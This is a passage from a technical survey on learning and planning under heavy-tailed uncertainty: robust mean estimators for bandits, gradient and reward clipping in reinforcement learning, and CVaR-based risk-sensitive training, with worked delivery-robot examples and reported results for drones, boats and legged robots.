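A planner that relies on the forecast takes the shortcut, and one that uses the largest set takes the detour. The side streets are never the best route, but in either case they take at most 5 minutes longer than the best one.

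Kurtz and van Parys tested the regret-based method on a purchasing problem with 50 items of uncertain cost. With Gaussian costs, ordinary robust optimisation gave its best results when the uncertainty set was too small to contain any of the training data, and its formal guarantee covered none of the test cases. Once the set's radius passed about 17% of the radius needed to cover 99% of the training data, enlarging the set further raised both the average and the worst cost. The regret-based method gave better combinations of average and worst cost than the alternatives for most of its settings.

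Kurtz and van Parys also generated Pareto costs with a tail index of 1.5, and they report a more favourable trade-off between average and worst-case cost across their experiments overall. Their uncertainty sets are ellipsoids shaped by the sample covariance, which suits the Pareto data poorly because the true variance is infinite. An item's mean cost is 3, but one cost in 100 exceeds 22 and one in 4,000 exceeds 250. The largest radius they use covers 99% of the training data, so that the largest sample does not determine it. The guarantee therefore excludes roughly the most extreme 1% of cases, where most of the harm from a heavy tail occurs.

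The method can also help when the engineer doesn't know how heavy the tail is. For a distribution with finite variance, halving the error of a good estimate of the mean takes four times as much data. With a tail index of 1.5, it takes at least eight times as much. Kurtz and van Parys compute an estimate and an error bound for each of several assumed tail weights, then look for a decision that does well under all of them. For estimating a mean, their error bound is at most about twice the bound for an engineer who knew the tail weight in advance, apart from a small allowance for checking several values.

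### Sampled errors in space-mission design

Spacecraft planners commonly model uncertainty as Gaussian, with a mean and a covariance. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach can become overly conservative or brittle when errors are non-Gaussian or the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. They instead start from an ordinary optimised trajectory and train a policy to correct it. In each training run, they simulate many spacecraft with sampled errors and penalise the policy if the 95% quantile of a quantity such as thrust or final miss distance exceeds its limit.

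Chaudhary and colleagues' main test is a 349-day flight from Earth to Mars. The initial position error has a standard deviation of 1.5 million km in each direction, and the trained policy has to reduce it to 150,000 km by arrival. Without uncertainty, the trajectory needs a total velocity change of 10.06 km/s. They report that the policy's fuel use at the upper quantile was competitive with that of an established method based on Gaussian errors, and that the policy stayed within the risk limits.

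This test can't reveal much excess caution from the Gaussian approximation. The non-Gaussian version uses uniform errors with the same variance, which never exceed 1.73 standard deviations. At the test's 5% risk limit, a one-sided margin is 1.64 standard deviations for Gaussian errors and 1.56 for uniform errors, so the Gaussian margin is only about 5% too wide for a single initial error. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, the Gaussian margin would be 3.7 standard deviations, more than twice the largest possible error. The test includes no heavy-tailed errors. The policy also receives only the mean and covariance of the current errors, so it can't detect a heavy tail in flight unless the tail changes one of them.

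### The price of an avoided failure

An engineer can compare nominal, robust and adaptive policies by running each through the same simulated missions and recording its number of failures and its reward before any failure penalty. Excluding the penalty from the reward avoids counting failures twice. The engineer can then plot reward against failures and discard any policy that is worse than another on both measures. For any two remaining policies, dividing the difference in reward by the difference in failures gives the reward lost per failure avoided.

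In dry weather, 1,000 trips by the shortcut on the slope earn 9,900 points and cause 10 slips, while 1,000 detours earn 4,000 points and cause none. The detour gives up 590 points for each slip it avoids, far more than the 50 points the robot loses by slipping. On ice, 1,000 trips by the shortcut earn 8,000 points and cause 200 slips, so the detour gives up only 20 points per avoided slip and is well worth taking.

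The observation rewards and exposures from Choi and Li's experiments give these prices:

| Change from the nominal planner | Gaussian models | Mixture and log-normal models |
|---|---|---|
| To the adaptive planner | 4.5 per avoided exposure | 34 |
| To the fixed worst-case planner | 35 | 242 |

In the Gaussian experiment, each exposure reduced the aircraft's reward by slightly over 50 points, so both changes were worth making. In the other experiment, an exposure took away 10 points immediately and at most about 50 more as its effects faded. The adaptive planner gave up 34 points for each exposure it avoided, which is within that range, while the fixed worst-case planner gave up 242, which is far above it. There was no reason to accept the fixed planner's larger loss, because the adaptive planner earned more reward and had fewer exposures in both experiments.

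These estimates are uncertain when the policies differ by only a few failures. The estimate of 242 is based on about 21 avoided exposures per flight and has a rough 95% interval of 175 to 390. If failures are too rare to count, the engineer needs importance sampling or a similar method. Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad, so objectives such as CVaR are better suited to losses that vary widely in size.

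The comparison should also include conditions outside the candidate models. Suppose the slope is sometimes icy, but the adaptive planner permanently dropped the icy model after 30 dry climbs. If a slip loses 50 points, the adaptive planner still earns more than the fixed worst-case planner unless ice is present on at least 47% of deliveries. If a slip loses 500 points, the fixed worst-case planner does better once about 1% of deliveries are icy.

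## Learning which action is best from heavy-tailed rewards

The planners in the surveillance experiments started with a short list of models that included the right one. A delivery robot in a new district may have no such list, so it has to learn which route earns the most by trying each one. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, an extreme reward from a single delivery can determine how the routes rank.

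Suppose nine trips along the canal earn 4, 6, 5, 5, 90, 4, 6, 5 and 5 points, while the high street always earns 7. The canal's sample mean is 14.4, about twice the high street's. Without the fifth trip it would be 5, and the high street would look better. If trips worth 90 points occur more often than about once in 42, the canal is the better route, but nine trips are too few to tell whether they do.

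With heavy-tailed rewards, the sample mean becomes reliable slowly as data accumulates. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) shows that the sample mean of $n$ independent rewards with variance $v$ exceeds the true mean by more than $\sqrt{3v/(\delta n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$, and that this bound is nearly exact for some distributions. For Gaussian rewards, $\ln(1/\delta)$ replaces $1/\delta$. When $\delta$ is one in a million, this reduces the factor $\sqrt{1/\delta} = 1{,}000$ to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)} \approx 3.7$.

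A learner needs such small values of $\delta$ because it compares the actions again at every step, and each comparison is another chance to go wrong. If $\delta$ is $1/t^2$ at step $t$, the sample mean's error bound is proportional to $t\sqrt{v/n}$. Since $n$ can't exceed $t$, this bound doesn't shrink toward zero. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) finds the same problem in UCRL2, a standard algorithm for Markov decision processes, where the error bound eventually exceeds the average rewards.

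### Three replacements for the sample mean

The alternatives assume that some moment of the rewards is finite. The $p$-th moment is the average of $|X|^p$, and for a power law it is finite only if $p$ is below the tail index. Bubeck and colleagues consider $1 < p \le 2$, where $p=2$ means finite variance. With a suitable estimator, the error shrinks in proportion to $(\ln(1/\delta)/n)^{(p-1)/p}$. For $p=2$ this gives the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but for $p=1.5$ the rate is slower, at $1/n^{1/3}$.

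The truncated mean replaces very large rewards with zero. The engineer chooses $p$ and a bound $u$ on the $p$-th moment, and the estimator zeroes the $t$-th reward if its size exceeds

$$\left(\frac{ut}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The estimator then divides the total by $n$. The threshold rises with $t$, so the bias from truncation fades. With $p=2$, $u=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold for the fifth canal trip is 12.9, so the 90 becomes 0 and the estimate is 4.4. Setting $u=100$ is a strong assumption, because a second moment of 100 allows 90-point trips at most about 1% of the time. Truncation also depends on a reward's distance from zero, so adding the same constant to every reward can change which action looks best.

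Median of means avoids that problem. It splits the rewards into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. For the canal, three blocks of three give

- 4, 6 and 5, with a mean of 5;
- 5, 90 and 4, with a mean of 33;
- 6, 5 and 5, with a mean of 5.3.

The median is 5.3, and it would still be 5.3 if the 90 were 9,000. The median is badly wrong only if about half the block means are, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. This example uses three blocks for illustration, but the formula in Bubeck and colleagues gives 24 at $\delta=0.05$. An engineer can compute the estimate without knowing $p$ or any moment bound, but needs both to say how accurate it is.

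Catoni's estimator keeps every reward but limits its influence. It finds the value $\hat\mu$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\bigl(\alpha(X_i-\hat\mu)\bigr)=0,$$

where $\psi(x)$ is close to $x$ for small deviations and grows only logarithmically for large ones. The scale $\alpha$ depends on $n$, $\delta$ and a bound on the variance, so this version requires $p=2$. With a variance bound of 100, the canal estimate is 11.6, still above the high street's 7. Nine rewards are too few here, since the guarantee at $\delta=0.05$ requires at least 12.

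In the table, $L$ stands for $\ln(1/\delta)$, and the error bounds assume finite variance.

| Estimator | Canal estimate | Needed to compute it | Error bound | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 14.4 | nothing | $\sqrt{3v/(\delta n)}$ | one total |
| Truncated mean | 4.4 | $p$ and a bound $u$ | $4\sqrt{uL/n}$ | one total |
| Median of means | 5.3 | number of blocks | about $14\sqrt{vL/n}$ | one total per block |
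| Catoni | 11.6 | variance bound | $2\sqrt{vL/n}$ | every reward |

All of these need the mean to exist. For rewards with no finite mean, *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) proposes a mean of medians instead.

### Bandits and the price of heavy tails

In a bandit problem, the simplest form of learning by trial, an agent picks one of $K$ actions at each of $T$ steps and sees only that action's reward. Its regret is the expected total reward from always taking the best action, minus the expected total from its own choices. If the best action earns 7 points a trip on average and the canal earns 5, each canal trip adds 2 points of regret.

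Bubeck and colleagues put a robust mean inside an upper-confidence rule. The agent computes an index for each action,

$$\hat\mu + v^{1/p}\left(\frac{c\ln t^2}{s}\right)^{(p-1)/p},$$

and takes the action with the highest one. Here $s$ counts how often the agent has tried the action, $v$ bounds the $p$-th moment, and $c$ depends on the estimator. The second term is the estimator's error bound, so an action scores highly if it has paid well or if the agent has rarely tried it. Each further trial narrows the error bound, and a poor action soon drops out of contention.

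With finite variance, this rule's regret grows at the same rate as it would with Gaussian rewards. If an action's mean reward is $\Delta$ below the best action's, the regret from choosing it grows as $\ln T/\Delta$. With only a finite $p$-th moment, $1/\Delta$ becomes $(1/\Delta)^{1/(p-1)}$, so a gap of 0.1 contributes a factor of 100 at $p=1.5$ instead of 10.

In the worst case over all possible gaps, regret grows as $T^{1/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with $\sqrt T$ for finite variance. For $p=1.5$ and a million steps, that is a regret of about 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the $T^{1/p}$ rate.

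The proof uses two actions whose reward is almost always zero. For $p=1.5$ and a million steps, both actions occasionally give a reward of about 1,600 points, the better one about 16 times in a million trials and the other about 8 times. An agent that divides its trials equally will see roughly 8 of these rewards from one action and 4 from the other, which is weak evidence of which is better even after all million steps. By then, its 500,000 trials of the worse action will have lost it an average of 0.0126 points each, or 6,300 points in total.

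### When nobody knows the tail

The upper-confidence rule needs $p$ and the moment bound, which both describe rare rewards that take the most data to observe. In *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Genalti and Metelli (2026) worked out how much performance is lost when these values are unknown. Their algorithm tries all actions in turn, computes a median of means for each, and then commits to the action with the highest estimate. With two actions and a million steps, the trial phase lasts about 13,000 steps.

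The table shows how worst-case regret grows and gives its value after a million steps, ignoring constant factors. The last row uses the version of the algorithm tuned for finite variance.

| Known in advance | $p=2$ | $p=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and the moment bound | $T^{1/2}$: 1,000 | $T^{2/3}$: 10,000 |
| $p$ only | $T^{2/3}$: 10,000 | $T^{3/4}$: 32,000 |
| Neither | $T^{2/3}$: 10,000 | $T^{7/9}$: 46,000 |

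Not knowing the bound at $p=2$ therefore increases regret as much as moving from $p=2$ to $p=1.5$ with full knowledge. Genalti and Metelli also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ across all values of $p$ at once. The extra regret comes from having to explore. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) studies a pricing problem with full feedback, where the learner sees enough after each round to evaluate the choices it did not make. In that setting, median of means matched the best rate for known tail parameters without using them, and in simulation it did better than a truncated mean tuned with the true parameters.

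An extra assumption can remove this penalty. In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) observe that a poor action looks just like a good one whose large rewards have not yet appeared. They call the best action's rewards visible if the ordinary rewards indicate well enough how much is missing. A rare event of probability $q$ will typically not occur in about $1/q$ trials, and the condition requires that the event's contribution to the mean be at most a fixed multiple of the standard error of the rewards seen so far.

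Suppose 3% of canal trips earn 90 points and the others vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The canal's true mean is then about 7.5. After 33 trips without a 90, the sample mean is about 2.5 points too low, but the standard error is only 0.12, so an upper bound must add at least 20 standard errors to reach the true mean. Power-law rewards are easier to handle, unless the tail index is close to 1, because moderately large rewards are evidence of larger ones.

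When the condition holds and the engineer knows the multiple, the regret of Do and Nguyen's algorithm grows only as $\ln T$. The algorithm discards a fixed number of extreme rewards per action, so the discarded share shrinks as trials accumulate. For a million steps it discards 332, and with a typical setting it tries each action about 3,100 times before it starts choosing. Conversely, they prove that if a strategy limits its exploration to a fixed multiple of $\ln T$, its regret grows as a power of $T$ on rewards that are not visible enough for that limit.

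### Newer methods and what they assume

Many actions share features, such as a route's length and number of crossings. A linear bandit uses $d$ such features to predict the average reward, so a trial of one action also informs the others. Tajdini and colleagues reduced the factor that multiplies $T^{1/p}$ in the best guarantee from 100 to about 46 when $p=1.5$ and $d=100$. They also raised the corresponding factor in the lower limit from about 5 to 22, after noticing that other researchers had misread an earlier result whose moment bound grew with the number of features.

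Rewards can also change over time or depend on an opponent. In the adversarial setting, the loss distributions can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Ito and Li, 2025) gave the first algorithms for linear bandits with heavy-tailed adversarial losses. The algorithms clip large losses, then subtract a bonus large enough to offset the resulting bias, so that clipping does not make the best action look worse than it is. One version also achieves logarithmic regret when the losses are drawn from a fixed distribution, without requiring the user to specify which case applies.

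*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this double guarantee to problems where each action also affects the next state. The algorithm skips very large losses and corrects for the skipping. Its regret grows as $T^{1/p}$ with adversarial losses and as $\ln T$ with random ones. If the transition probabilities are also unknown, the guarantee further requires that, among outcomes beyond any given size, losses at least offset gains on average, which rules out a route whose extreme outcomes are mostly large gains.

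In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg (2026) do without the error bound. They split an action's losses into batches, average each batch, adjust each average slightly downward, and take a low quantile of the results. At $\delta=0.05$, they use the second-lowest of 78 adjusted averages. Whatever the distribution, each adjusted average has at least a 1 in 13 chance of falling below the true mean loss, so the second-lowest is very probably an optimistic estimate. This optimism encourages exploration without any moment bound. For heavy tails, the losses must be non-negative and have finite variance, but the learner doesn't need to know the variance.

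Often the robot cannot experiment and has only a log of past trips under an old policy. The usual estimate is importance sampling again, with each logged reward weighted by how much more often the new policy would take that action. A rarely logged action can get an enormous weight, which makes the weighted rewards heavy-tailed even if the rewards are not. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the average of the weighted rewards $z_i$ with

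$$\frac1\lambda\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda z_i}\right),\qquad \lambda<0.$$

A huge $z_i$ adds almost nothing to the sum. With $\lambda=-0.1$, the estimate from the nine canal rewards is 6.2, however large the biggest one is. In a simulation with Pareto rewards of tail index 1.5 and mean 1, this estimator's mean squared error from 10,000 samples was 0.05, compared with 0.84 for the average. Its bias was 0.16 and did not shrink as the sample size grew from 10 to 10,000, because $\lambda$ stayed fixed.

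| Method | What the engineer supplies or assumes |
|---|---|
| Tajdini and colleagues, linear bandits | $p$ and the moment bound |
| Zhao and colleagues, adversarial linear bandits | $p$ and the moment bound |
| Chen and colleagues, Markov decision processes | $p$ and the moment bound, plus the condition on huge losses if transitions are unknown |
| Cassel and Rosenberg, quantile of means | non-negative losses with finite variance |
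| Behnamnia and colleagues, logged data | non-negative rewards, a finite $p$-th moment after weighting, and a choice of $\lambda$ |

Behnamnia and colleagues also tested their estimator on several datasets, with noisy rewards and with estimated action probabilities, and report that it learned better policies than competing estimators did. Support for the other four methods is mainly mathematical. Over the few thousand trips a robot might make, the constants hidden in these regret bounds can matter more than the exponent.

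### Clipped gradients in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions. Each update moves the network's parameters along a gradient, the direction that most improves the estimated reward. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) studied these gradients in PPO, a widely used algorithm, on eight simulated control tasks. It used kurtosis as a rough measure of how heavy the gradients' tails were, and found that they grew heavier as training went on.

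They traced this to two quantities that multiply the gradient. The first is an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than a second network predicted. Only the negative advantages became heavy-tailed during training. The second is the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that collected the data. If both policies are Gaussian with the same mean and the current one has a standard deviation $r$ times as large, with $r>1$, the ratio has tail index $r^2/(r^2-1)$. A standard deviation 42% larger is enough to give the ratio infinite variance.

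Garg and colleagues found that PPO's clipping of the ratios and gradients mostly offsets the heavy tails. They then replaced the clipping with a multidimensional median of means to combine gradients, and nearly matched PPO's performance. This supports their explanation of why clipping works, but it doesn't show that the extreme gradients were useless, because the tests measured average reward on tasks without rare catastrophes.

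Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$. *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) explains that this keeps the variance of the update finite even if the noise has infinite variance. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes proofs that the training methods Adam and AdaGrad can converge poorly under such noise, and that clipping fixes this.

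Clipping also introduces bias. Suppose 99 training examples each have a gradient of +1 and one has a gradient of −200. The average is −1.01, so the parameter should decrease. If each gradient is clipped at 10, the average becomes +0.89, and the parameter moves the wrong way on every pass through the data. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold can shift the final answer like this when the noise is asymmetric. It also shows that clipping may help little when the noise has more than two finite moments, because ordinary averaging of the iterates then works well.

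Raising the clipping threshold $\tau$ reduces the bias. If the noise has a finite $q$-th moment with $q>2$, *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) gives a bias proportional to $\tau^{1-q}$, so with $q=3$, doubling the threshold divides the bias by four. The threshold has to keep rising during training to remove the bias entirely (*Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, 2025), and this eventually switches clipping off.

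### When the extreme reward is real

Like the robust filters, these methods reduce the influence of extreme values whether they are errors or real events. If the robot lost 5,000 points because a train hit it, discarding the loss hides the most important fact about the route, which is that a train can hit the robot there.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for taking a shortcut over a level crossing, but on one trip in 200 a train destroys the robot, which loses 5,000 points. A detour always earns 6 points. Many engineers clip rewards to a fixed range to stabilise training. In this example, the range is −10 to 10.

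| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | −15 | 6 |
| Average after clipping | 9.9 | 6 |
| Median of means, 24 blocks of 20 trips | almost always 10 | 6 |

With clipped rewards, the ruinous action looks best, and more data only increases the learner's confidence in that error. Median of means eventually corrects the error, but only once more than half the blocks contain an accident. That takes about 139 trips per block, or about 3,300 trips and 17 destroyed robots in total.

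The error bound allows for this if it uses the right variance. The shortcut's variance is about 125,000, so the guaranteed error of median of means after 480 trips is around 400 points, and the engineer can conclude very little from an estimate of 10. Problems arise when someone bounds the second moment using only ordinary trips. With the shortcut's true second moment, the truncated mean's threshold at $\delta=0.05$ is high enough to include accidents after about 600 trips. With a bound of 100, which fits every trip without an accident, that takes about 750,000 trips. An engineer who sets the bound after 100 trips has a 61% chance of having seen no accident.

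Even a correct bound doesn't make the upper-confidence rule safe. The rule adds the error bound to the estimate, so the robot is more likely to try the shortcut because its average is so uncertain. This helps when looking for rare large rewards, but here it can put the robot in front of a train. Where a trial can destroy the robot, the engineer should subtract the error bound instead, or use other knowledge to rule out the action.

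The opposite mistake is also possible. If 3% of canal trips earn 90 points, the canal averages about 7.5 points a trip, which is better than the high street. Clipping rewards at 10 lowers the canal's average to about 5.2, so the robot would permanently give up the better route.

An engineer who needs clipping for stability can still record how much is clipped from each reward. The true average equals the clipped average plus the average amount clipped off. For the shortcut, that is 9.9 minus 24.95, or about −15. The estimate of 24.95 is very noisy because it depends on a handful of accidents, and improving it is a tail-measurement problem, as with sensor errors. But a large value shows that the ranking of actions depends on the clipped events, whose causes the engineer can then check one by one. The engineer also needs the unclipped record for objectives that give extra weight to extreme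 losses.

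## Training policies against rare large losses

A delivery robot's policy can maximise average reward and still have a small chance of disaster, because one terrible trip in thousands hardly changes the average. To make the robot avoid such trips, an engineer has to give them more weight in the training objective. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank two policies differently even when both have the same average reward.

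### Two routes with the same average loss

Suppose two routes each delay the robot by an average of 10 minutes. On the market route, the delay is either zero or 20 minutes, with equal probability. On the canal path, the delay is 9 minutes on 99% of trips and 109 minutes on the other 1%, when someone has locked a gate.

| Measure of loss, in minutes | Market route | Canal path |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
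| Standard deviation | 10 | 9.95 |
| Worst case | 20 | 109 |
| Average of the worst 50% of trips | 20 | 11 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 20 | 29 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 20 | 109 |

The two routes have the same expected reward. A variance penalty very slightly favours the canal path, despite the locked gate. It would give the canal path the same score as a route that loses 11 minutes on 99% of trips and saves 89 minutes on the rest, because it penalises unexpected gains as well as unexpected losses.

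The market route has the better worst case, but comparing worst cases leaves out how likely they are. If the market route also had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000 minutes, the canal path would rank higher by this criterion.

The last three rows show conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at levels of 50%, 95% and 99%. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. It accounts for both the size and the probability of extreme losses, but the engineer has to choose the level. Here the canal path looks better at 50% and worse at 95%.

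### CVaR under light and heavy tails

If $q_\beta$ is the loss that a policy stays below with probability $\beta$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_\beta\,d\beta=\min_u\left\{u+\frac{E[\max(X-u,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

The first form averages the quantiles beyond $\alpha$. The second is convenient for training because an algorithm can adjust $u$ and the policy together. For the canal path at 95%, the best $u$ is 9. The average excess over 9 is $0.01\times100=1$, so the CVaR is $9+1/0.05=29$.

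Let $q$ be the $\alpha$ quantile of a loss with mean 0 and variance 1. This is also the safety margin for a risk limit of $1-\alpha$. The integral equals $\varphi(q)/(1-\alpha)$ for a Gaussian loss, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $1/\bigl(\pi(1-\alpha)(1+q^2)\bigr)$ for a Student-t loss with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Level | CVaR, Gaussian | CVaR, Student-t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
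| 95% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 3.4 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 99.99% | 4.0 | 19.3 | 4.9 |

An engineer who limits the 99.9% CVaR to 4 and estimates it with a Gaussian would approve this policy, although its true CVaR is more than twice the limit. Part of the gap comes from losses beyond the quantile. At 99.9%, the Gaussian CVaR is 9% above its quantile, while the Student-t CVaR is 51% above its quantile. For a power law with tail index $a$, the ratio of CVaR to quantile approaches $a/(a-1)$.

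### Learning quantiles of the return

A standard value-based learner predicts the expected return of each action, where the return is the total discounted reward from that point on. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the distribution of the return. In a common design, a neural network outputs $K$ quantiles of the return for each action, at the evenly spaced levels $(k-\frac12)/K$ for $k=1,\dots,K$. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this design for spacecraft.

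To learn the 10% quantile, the network raises its estimate by a step proportional to 0.1 when a return is above it, and lowers it by a step proportional to 0.9 when a return is below it. These steps balance when 10% of returns fall below the estimate. The robot can learn before a trip ends by using the reward it has just received plus the discounted quantiles predicted for the next state in place of the full return.

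An extreme return moves a quantile estimate no further than a moderate return on the same side of the estimate. However, averaging the whole predicted distribution can make the learner sensitive to outliers again. Bossaerts, Huang and Yadav (2020) found in *Exploiting Distributional Temporal Difference Learning to Deal with Tail Risk* that with heavy-tailed rewards, outliers kept changing the preferred action even after long training. They replaced the plain average with a robust one.

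With the quantiles available, an engineer can adjust the policy's caution without retraining. Suppose the network predicts four quantiles of the return for two actions:

- driving fast: −6, 10, 14 and 18
- driving slowly: 5, 6, 7 and 8

If the robot averages all four, driving fast scores higher, at 9 versus 6.5. If it averages only the lower two, which approximates CVaR at the 50% level, driving slowly scores higher, at 5.5 versus 2.

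This method estimates very rare losses poorly. With 64 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at 0.8%, so no estimate describes the worst 0.1% of returns. Networks that take any quantile level as input avoid the fixed grid, but if training draws the levels uniformly, only one in a thousand falls below 0.1%.

### Caution in drones and boats

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, used distributional reinforcement learning to fly a 27.5 g drone among obstacles. The drone had four laser sensors, facing forwards, backwards and to each side, so it could miss obstacles between the beams. In each training episode, the policy averaged a randomly chosen share of the worst predicted returns. In flight, the drone adjusted this share itself, averaging a smaller share to be more cautious when the lower half of its predicted returns spread out.

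The table shows their results in 100 simulated rooms with 12 obstacles each.

| Returns averaged | Reached the goal | Collided | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Worst 50% | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| Worst 25% | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| Worst 10% | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| Adjusted in flight | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

Greater caution reduced collisions, but the most cautious fixed setting ran out of time on about a quarter of its flights. In 15 real flights per setting, the risk-neutral drone crashed five times, while the adaptive drone and the one using the worst 10% never crashed. The adaptive drone was the faster of these two, but 15 flights each are too few to compare their safety.

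A later test did not reproduce the advantage of adjusting caution in flight. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar drone and found a success rate of 69% with the adaptive rule and 70% with the best fixed setting. They also simulated a boat avoiding obstacles in unseen currents. In the easiest setting, the boat reached its goal on 93% of trips when it scored actions by the average of all returns, but on only 31% when it used the average of the worst quarter. Only about 1% of trips timed out, so most failures were collisions or departures from the permitted area. The cautious score did not produce safe behaviour. The boat's network had trained with risk-neutral choices, so it had little practice with the situations that cautious choices led to.

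Zhang and colleagues trained the network on many weightings of the quantiles. At deployment, they scored each action under the least favourable weights within a small distance of equal weights. In the hardest boat setting, success rose from 73% for the ordinary risk-neutral method to 87%. Most of this gain came from training, since the newly trained network reached 83% when it averaged all returns. For the drone, the two ways of scoring actions were almost tied at 84%. The permitted change in the weights could lower an action's score by only about 1.4% of the standard deviation of its returns.

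### Collision rates on wheels and legs

Another approach maximises average reward while limiting CVaR. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a wheeled robot to cross a simulated arena with eight obstacles. The method limited the 90%-level CVaR of the number of time steps the robot spent within half a metre of an obstacle.

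| Training method | Success | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 77% | 15% | not reported |
| Penalty on average cost | 90% | 4% | 1.17 |
| CVaR limit, Gaussian estimate | 88% | 12% | 1.79 |
| CVaR limit, earlier quantile method | 76% | 24% | 3.22 |
| CVaR limit, new quantile method | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

The new method had far fewer collisions than the one with a Gaussian estimate, but the Gaussian assumption may not explain the difference. The earlier quantile method also avoids that assumption, and it had the most collisions in the table. Episodes lasted at most 300 steps, which bounded the cost, so this experiment did not test a heavy tail. Average cost was a poor guide to safety because a collision ended the episode, so a quick crash could have a lower total cost than a slow, safe pass close to an obstacle.

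In 500 trials with a physical robot in a matching laboratory layout, the new policy succeeded 90% of the time and collided 8% of the time. A check for whether small sensor errors could lead to an unsafe action passed 99.1% of states in simulation and 99.2% in reality, so it did not detect whatever made collisions nearly five times as common in reality.

More caution does not always help a walking robot. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained one policy for average reward and others with limits on the average of their worst returns. They compared three of these policies on a four-legged robot.

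| Policy | Success on a ramp | Success on rough grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward only | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |
| Limit on the worst 25% | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Limit on the worst 5% | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |

The most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials, but it stayed upright most often on the grass. Each policy had only 15 trials on each surface, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose among the policies with an upper-confidence rule. On flat ground and on the ramp, the robot settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the grass, it ruled out the policy that fell least often, because that policy earned the least reward. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their rule does not favour safer policies with lower rewards.

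### Ten useful episodes in 10,000

Estimating CVaR at the 99.9% level from 10,000 episodes uses only the ten worst episodes. With Gaussian losses, the standard error is about 4% of the true value. With the Student-t losses, it is about 21%, because one or two extreme episodes can dominate the average. Training needs a new estimate after every change to the policy, so it may reward a change only because the new sample happened to include fewer extreme losses.

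To use more of the data, Davar and colleagues fit a generalized Pareto distribution to all losses above a lower threshold $u$ and extrapolate. If $\xi$ and $\sigma$ are the fitted shape and scale, and $s$ is the share of losses above $u$ divided by $1-\alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^\xi-1}{\xi}\right).$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 episodes lose more than 10 points, and the fit gives $\sigma=5$ and $\xi=0.3$. Then $s=0.05/0.001=50$, and the estimated CVaR is 70 points. The estimate now depends on 500 episodes, but it is sensitive to the shape of the tail and would be 97 points with $\xi=0.4$.

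To improve a policy, the algorithm estimates CVaR, changes one policy parameter slightly, and estimates CVaR again with the same threshold and random numbers. The difference shows which way to move that parameter. The algorithm chooses the threshold automatically. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, it averages the worst episodes instead.

Davar and colleagues first tested this on losses drawn from generalized Pareto distributions with $\xi$ of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They used 2,000 episodes per step and a level of 99.8%, so the ordinary estimate relied on four episodes. The tail fit found the best policy setting faster in every case, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. This test favored the tail fit because the losses followed the fitted model exactly. In a financial example with a single policy parameter, the tail fit again had smaller errors, especially with 1,000 simulated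 paths per step. Neither method settled exactly on the best value.

### An option-hedging experiment

Changing one parameter at a time is too slow for a neural network, so Pérez Mendoza and Godin calculate all the changes at once by differentiating the CVaR formula through the simulated losses and the fitted tail. They hold the threshold fixed during each update. In their main test, they train a network with about 9,900 parameters to hedge an option.

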